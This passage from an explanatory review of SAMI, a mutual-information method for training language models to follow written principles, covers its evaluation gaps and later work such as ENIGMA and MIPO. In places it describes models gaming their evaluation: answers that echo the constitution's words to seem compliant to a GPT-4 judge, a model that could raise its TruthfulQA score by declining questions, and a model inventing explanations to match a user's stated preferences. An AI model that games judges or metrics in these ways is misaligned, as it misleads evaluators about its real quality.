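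The error bars also cover only the variation between queries. Another training run, with different queries or a different sample of constitutions, could give somewhat different results, and with so few gradient steps the choice of batches might matter.

The win rates measure which answer GPT-4 judged to fit the constitution better, not which was more accurate or useful. On a question about lock-picking, the answer that fits better could easily be less accurate or less useful. GPT-4 may also have favored answers that only sounded compliant. It read the constitution next to each answer, and the trained model sometimes described its own answer in the constitution's words or mentioned the constitution outright. A person might ignore this, but a language model could take it as a sign of compliance. The headline results involve no human raters, who could have caught this problem.

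The researchers did not run constitutional AI, RLHF or DPO on the same data, so the experiments cannot show whether SAMI is better or worse than the methods it is meant to replace. A DPO comparison would have been fairly easy to set up, because both datasets come with human preference labels, which the researchers discarded. They also did not test the prompting method of Lin and colleagues, which needs no training. The SAMI researchers say in their review of earlier work that this method can match Mistral 7B Instruct, which is about the level SAMI reached with Mistral 7B.

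The authors acknowledge several of these gaps. The experiments covered only dialogue and summarization, and every conversation had a single turn, so they did not test whether a model would keep following its constitution after a user pushed back. The authors suggest testing multi-turn conversations, a wider range of tasks, constitutions with more principles, and personas with different preferences. They also propose comparing the trained Llama 3 70B with Meta's instruction-tuned version on a standard benchmark. Without that comparison, the third experiment shows only that SAMI improved on a base model.

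### How much human input was left?

The abstract says that the model learned "without using preference labels, demonstrations, or human oversight". This is accurate about preference labels and demonstrations in SAMI's own training, but human judgement still influenced the models in other ways.

Hand-editing the dialogue principles was likely a minor factor, since the researchers did it to shorten the prompts. Removing answers that began with "I'm sorry" may have had a larger effect. In the published samples, the base model opens its refusals with those words, while the trained model opens with "I understand your request" or "Thank you for your query". Under the harmlessness principle, answers should offer detailed alternatives, so a curt refusal fits it badly. By removing many curt refusals with a simple text filter, the researchers were selecting better examples of the principle. Some of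 the 77% could come from this filter, and the main results do not separate its effect from that of the loss.

The researchers also shaped the answers through the prompt. They made each summary begin with "The post", because this made the answers more consistent. They also included a template in which a user thanks the model for a great summary that followed the constitution. Shaping the prompt takes much less work than writing examples, but someone still had to find out what worked.

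More fundamentally, SAMI depends on the models that write the principles. Claude Opus and Mistral 7B Instruct are both instruction-tuned, so they had already learned from human examples or feedback how to respond to a request for principles. The weak-writer experiment reduces this dependence without removing it. The researchers used Mistral 7B Instruct's principles unedited, and SAMI-trained Mistral 7B still beat its base model 71% of the time, so this experiment gives the clearest support for the claim about oversight. A stricter test would have the base model write its own principles.

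## Later experiments by other researchers

Only three groups have trained models with SAMI or a similar method since 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the original dialogue and summarization experiments. But the later work fills some gaps in the SAMI paper by comparing SAMI with DPO and supervised fine-tuning, and sometimes by measuring accuracy as well as adherence to principles.

### A wider range of tasks

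In October 2024 Govande, also at Stanford, tried SAMI on Llama 3.1 8B with eight datasets covering mathematics, coding, roleplay and other tasks. Govande thanks Fränken and the laboratory that developed SAMI for making the work possible, so the test was not fully independent.

The base model was supposed to write its own training answers, as in the original method, but its answers gave too little signal to train on. Govande instead used answers written by the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Meta had already trained that version with human feedback, so the experiment was no longer self-supervised in the original sense.

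Model size alone probably does not explain the failure, since Fränken and colleagues succeeded with a base model of about the same size, Mistral 7B. The wider mix of tasks may have been the problem, but Govande gives no figures for the failed attempt. In a separate experiment on mathematics, Govande did get usable answers from the base Mistral 7B, but only by filtering heavily. Govande kept a pair only if the step-by-step answer was at least three times as long as the concise one, the two opened differently, and neither got stuck in a loop. A base model's answers may therefore be good enough once pairs without a clear contrast are removed.

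For the main comparison, Govande fine-tuned the Llama base model on good example answers, then trained one copy with a single iteration of SAMI and another with DPO. The models answered the 80 varied questions in MT-Bench. When GPT-4 judged how well the answers fit a constitution, SAMI beat the fine-tuned model 58.15% of the time and DPO 57.5% of the time. SAMI did best in mathematics and roleplay, and worst in coding and science.

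Govande's comparison of SAMI with DPO, which the SAMI paper lacked, is weak evidence. With one comparison for each of the 80 questions, the standard error would be 5.6 percentage points, so 57.5% would be only 1.3 standard errors above chance. Govande seems to have made more comparisons, but repeating them on the same questions adds less information than using new questions would. The DPO pairs also seem to have come from the same machine-written answers, so the result does not show how SAMI compares with training on human preferences.

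### Following principles and answering well

Govande also had GPT-4 pick the better answer without showing it any principles. All three models then tied, with win rates between 49% and 51%. The SAMI model's answers fit its principles better, but GPT-4 did not judge them better overall.

The paper does not make clear whether the models still had a constitution in their prompts for this test. If they did, following it more closely made no noticeable difference to quality. If they did not, the tie means only that SAMI left the model's ordinary answers about as good as before, which would be unsurprising because SAMI favours no constitution over any other. The test also had so few questions that the true difference could be several points in either direction.

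A model's default behaviour and its ability to follow instructions can change separately. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon took that side by default. With more training, they also became worse at arguing for the other side when told to. This happened with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO.

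Most of this loss came with a failure to recognize which of two answers matched the requested view. When Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned the models only to recognize the matching answer, the models regained much of the lost ability and mostly kept their default views. This is encouraging for SAMI, since its loss function also trains a model to match answers with instructions, and it trains both sides equally. But they did not test SAMI, so it is not known whether it would prevent or repair this kind of loss of ability.

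Accuracy is a more direct measure of quality than a judge's opinion. Govande trained Mistral 7B on mathematics and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with these gains in percentage points:

| Training | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| SAMI | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.2 | 10.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning did about three times as well as SAMI, probably because it used only the step-by-step answers, which someone had already chosen as the ones worth copying. SAMI learned equally from the concise answers, which are less useful for word problems. On the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 problems, SAMI's 1.1-point gain would be about 15 more correct answers, which could easily be chance. Adding SAMI after supervised fine-tuning did not improve single-attempt accuracy.

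### SAMI inside reinforcement learning

In ENIGMA, Seneque and colleagues added a SAMI-style term to reinforcement learning. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, on up to 20,000 questions, each with one of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation's editorial principles in the prompt. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each question, here four, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The basic reward is 1 if the reasoning and the answer are inside the right tags and 0 otherwise, and no reward depends on whether the answer is correct.

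ENIGMA uses SAMI's contrast in two ways during training. It adds the row and column losses to the training objective with a small weight, and it gives an answer extra reward if the model can match that answer to its own principle rather than to two others drawn at random. The extra reward helps because GRPO otherwise has nothing to learn from once all four answers are in the right format and score 1. ENIGMA also penalizes large changes in the model's internal representations, which SAMI does not.

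The contrast can require a lot of computation. To compare several principles on one question, the model must score every answer under every principle, so the number of scores grows with the square of the number of principles. In the simplest version, each training step took about ten times as long as with GRPO alone. Seneque and colleagues instead compared prompts and answers that were already in the same batch, which reduced the time per step to between 1.0 and 1.2 times GRPO's.

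The version that takes less compute, however, compares each answer with prompts that contain other questions as well as other principles, according to the paper's appendix. An answer is easy to match to its own question whatever principle came with it, so the loss can fall even if the principle has no effect. SAMI avoids this by holding the question fixed. ENIGMA's extra reward also holds the question fixed, but the researchers limited it to about a fifth of the total reward.

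The researchers trained two ENIGMA models, one for each set of machine-written negative principles (the simple negations and the rewritten ones). They trained two more models with GRPO alone, adding random noise to the reward for one of them. They tested all four on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

| Model | Information estimate (nats) | TruthfulQA | GPQA |
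|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B before training | not reported | 38.1% | 13.6% |
| GRPO | −0.019 | 36.1% | 14.1% |
| GRPO with random noise | 0.008 | 33.9% | 18.3% |
| ENIGMA, simple negations | 0.102 | 24.0% | 23.7% |
| ENIGMA, rewritten negatives | 0.094 | 50.2% | 20.5% |

The two ENIGMA models have almost the same information estimate, and both values are small compared with the ceiling of 1.10 nats for three candidates. But one model gained 12.1 points on TruthfulQA and the other lost 14.1, so the estimate is a poor indicator of whether a model became more truthful.

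*ReSteer* (2026), a paper on robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, describes a similar problem, in which a robot with high conditional mutual information may react to its instructions erratically or reliably do the wrong thing.

Seneque and colleagues argue that the choice of principles matters more than the amount of information. They also propose an index, calculated before training, to predict which principles will work best. Two runs are too few to establish this, and it is unclear how the negative principles could have caused the difference, since both sets have the same positive principles. As the paper describes the training, every prompt contains a positive principle, and the alternatives in the extra reward are positive too. If the negatives never entered the training, the two runs had the same inputs and the 26-point gap on TruthfulQA is random variation. The paper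 mentions variation between random seeds but does not report its size.

The benchmark gains are also doubtful. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and every model in the table is below that. The original model probably gave many answers that the scoring program could not read, so some of the improvement may be in how the models present answers rather than in their knowledge of science. Random noise carries no information about science, yet adding it to the GRPO reward raised the score to 18.3%.

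TruthfulQA has a different problem, because it accepts "I have no comment" as a correct answer. The ENIGMA model with rewritten negatives gave that reply when asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. When the prompt did not ask for reasoning, the model correctly answered that the seeds are generally harmless. A model could raise its score considerably by declining more questions, and the paper does not report how often this model declined.

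Even if the gains are real, the experiments don't show that SAMI caused them, because the GRPO models lack the SAMI loss, the extra reward and the penalty on internal changes, and no run adds these one at a time.

### Training against a fixed reference model

Nam and colleagues published the most useful test of SAMI so far, although their main aim was to introduce another method, Mutual Information Preference Optimization (MIPO). They presented MIPO at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It replaces SAMI's loss with ordinary DPO. The model first answers a request, such as "Explain random variables", with the user's context in the prompt, such as a doctorate in mathematics. It then answers the same request with the context missing or swapped for another user's. DPO treats the first answer as the preferred one.

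Two of SAMI's neighbours, RLCD and self-rewarding contrastive distillation, also label an answer by the prompt that produced it. Nam and colleagues add an argument about what DPO learns from such pairs. DPO compares the trained model with a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. The rejected answers show what the reference model writes without the right context. The ideal way to tell the two kinds of answer apart is to ask how much the context raises an answer's probability, so DPO ends up rewarding

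r = ln [ π_ref(y | x, c) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here π_ref is the reference model's probability. This is the log ratio from the definition of conditional mutual information, but calculated with a fixed model.

Suppose the reference model gives the mathematician a technical answer 60% of the time and a simple one 40% of the time. Without the context, those figures are 35% and 65%. With a penalty weight of 1 for moving away from the reference model, the ideal trained model gives the technical answer a weight of 0.60 × 0.60/0.35 = 1.03 and the simple one a weight of 0.40 × 0.40/0.65 = 0.25. Scaling these weights to sum to 1 gives the technical answer a probability of 81%.

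The derivation treats the answers a model gives without a context as an average of its answers over all contexts. This is only an approximation, because a language model with no information about the user may have a default style.

Nam and colleagues think the fixed reference makes the score harder to exploit. A model rewarded for mutual information computed from its own changing probabilities can learn to use signals, such as a stock opening word, that identify the context without helping the user. The reference model does not use those signals, so MIPO does not reward them.

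They tested this by using reinforcement learning to maximize mutual information calculated from the trained model's own probabilities. On average, this did little or nothing for four of the five models and made the smallest Qwen model clearly worse. The test does not isolate the benefit of a fixed reference, because it changed the training algorithm as well as the source of the probabilities. SAMI also scores answers with the trained model's own probabilities, and it did far better. One possible reason is that SAMI's training answers stay fixed during each iteration, which gives the model less opportunity to exploit a signal it has just produced.

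### A direct comparison with SAMI

Nam and colleagues, none of whom co-wrote the SAMI paper, ran SAMI on five instruction-tuned models and three datasets, using descriptions of users' preferences instead of constitutions. A larger model from the same family scored how well each answer fit the user. The win rates below are averages over the three datasets, with ties included. They compare each model's answers with answers chosen by real users or written by GPT-4o, so they are not comparable with the win rates in the SAMI paper.

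| Model | Prompting only | Supervised fine-tuning | SAMI | MIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 76.6% | 77.5% | 89.1% | 89.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.4% | 84.4% | 89.8% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47.3% | 45.1% | 66.1% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 62.9% | 61.1% | 70.6% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.0% | 69.6% | 71.0% | 71.4% |

This is the best outside evidence that SAMI makes models follow written instructions more closely. SAMI improved every model on average, including those that were already instruction-tuned. It also beat supervised fine-tuning on the models' own answers in every comparison, whereas Govande found the reverse on mathematics. The difference makes sense because learning to tell contexts apart helps a model fit its answers to the user, while copying good solutions is more useful for solving word problems.

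MIPO's lead over SAMI is small and depends partly on how the researchers reported it. For each model and dataset, they report MIPO's best result from several ways of choosing the rejected answers. With the missing-context version used throughout, MIPO and SAMI each win six of the twelve comparisons on the four smaller models. The researchers write that SAMI "performs comparably".

MIPO's gains, 3–16% on personalization and 51% for Qwen2.5 1.5B, are relative increases over prompting. The 51% gain is about 24 percentage points, and the 3% gain is a little over two.

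These results mostly measure how well answers fit the context, not how good they are. The judge is instructed to assess only how well an answer addresses the user's preference. In one sample, a user asks for answers that consider dietary restrictions, cultural tastes and health, then asks why someone in a dialogue decided to go out for a salad. The MIPO model answers under headings such as "Dietary Preferences" and "Cultural Tastes", and suggests that the person may have a cultural preference for salads. The answer reflects the user's request, but nothing in the dialogue supports that explanation. A fixed reference does not prevent this, because ordinary language models also tend to repeat words from the prompt.

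Some human judgement also entered the training, because for two of the three datasets GPT-4o wrote descriptions of users' preferences after reading which answers real people had chosen. SAMI and MIPO both trained on these descriptions, but neither used the choices directly as labels.

Nam and colleagues also tested whether rejected answers need to be plausible by replacing them with random strings of letters and numbers, which are very easy to tell from real text. This removed all of Llama 3.2 1B's gain on one benchmark and made Qwen2.5 1.5B worse than with prompting alone. Llama 3.2 3B still improved, but by less than with real answers. Rejected answers therefore generally need to be plausible, which is a reason to write SAMI's antitheses carefully.

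MIPO does have the practical advantage of working on plain mathematics problems, which have no constitution for SAMI to swap. It contrasts an answer to the problem with an answer to an unrelated problem. SAMI can be used on such benchmarks if someone chooses principles to add to the prompt, as Govande did with GSM8K, so Nam and colleagues' conclusion that it "cannot be used" on them is too strong.

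MIPO raised average accuracy on mathematics and multiple-choice questions by 20% for Llama 3.2 1B, from 37.7% to 45.3%, and by roughly 1–4% for the other models. These gains are better evidence of improved answers than any judge's score, but the researchers did not run SAMI on these tasks.

Like the MIPO paper, *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats DPO as maximizing mutual information. It derives RLHF the same way and argues that such training can only amplify abilities the base model already has. This resembles the hypothesis behind SAMI, but the argument adds little support for it. The paper counts a model as able to answer a question if it gives the right answer any probability above zero, and language models give at least a tiny probability to almost any text.

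### Scale and adoption

The largest model in any published test of SAMI is still Llama 3 70B, from the original paper. Nam and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B with MIPO, and four judge models rated its responses above those from prompting in 54% to 62% of comparisons. Nam and colleagues did not run SAMI at that size. Seneque and colleagues expect ENIGMA to work on models with more than 100 billion parameters but have used it to train only the 1-billion-parameter Gemma.

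In tests by Nam and colleagues, SAMI's gain over prompting fell from 18.7 points for Qwen2.5 1.5B to 7.7 for the 3B version and 2.0 for the 7B version. They trained the 7B version only once, so its figure is less certain. But the gain would be expected to shrink if larger instruction-tuned models already make good use of the context in their prompts. Current frontier models are far more capable than any of these, so SAMI might add very little to them.

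No AI developer appears to have reported using SAMI to train a released model. The broadcaster's researchers present ENIGMA as research and say that their prompts are not optimized for production. In *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026), Xie, Ban and colleagues, some of them at China Telecom, explore a related idea. They train a model to follow numerical weights for goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness, using an InfoNCE term to make answers under different weights easier to tell apart. Unlike SAMI, their method also uses a separate reward model for each goal to decide which answers are better.
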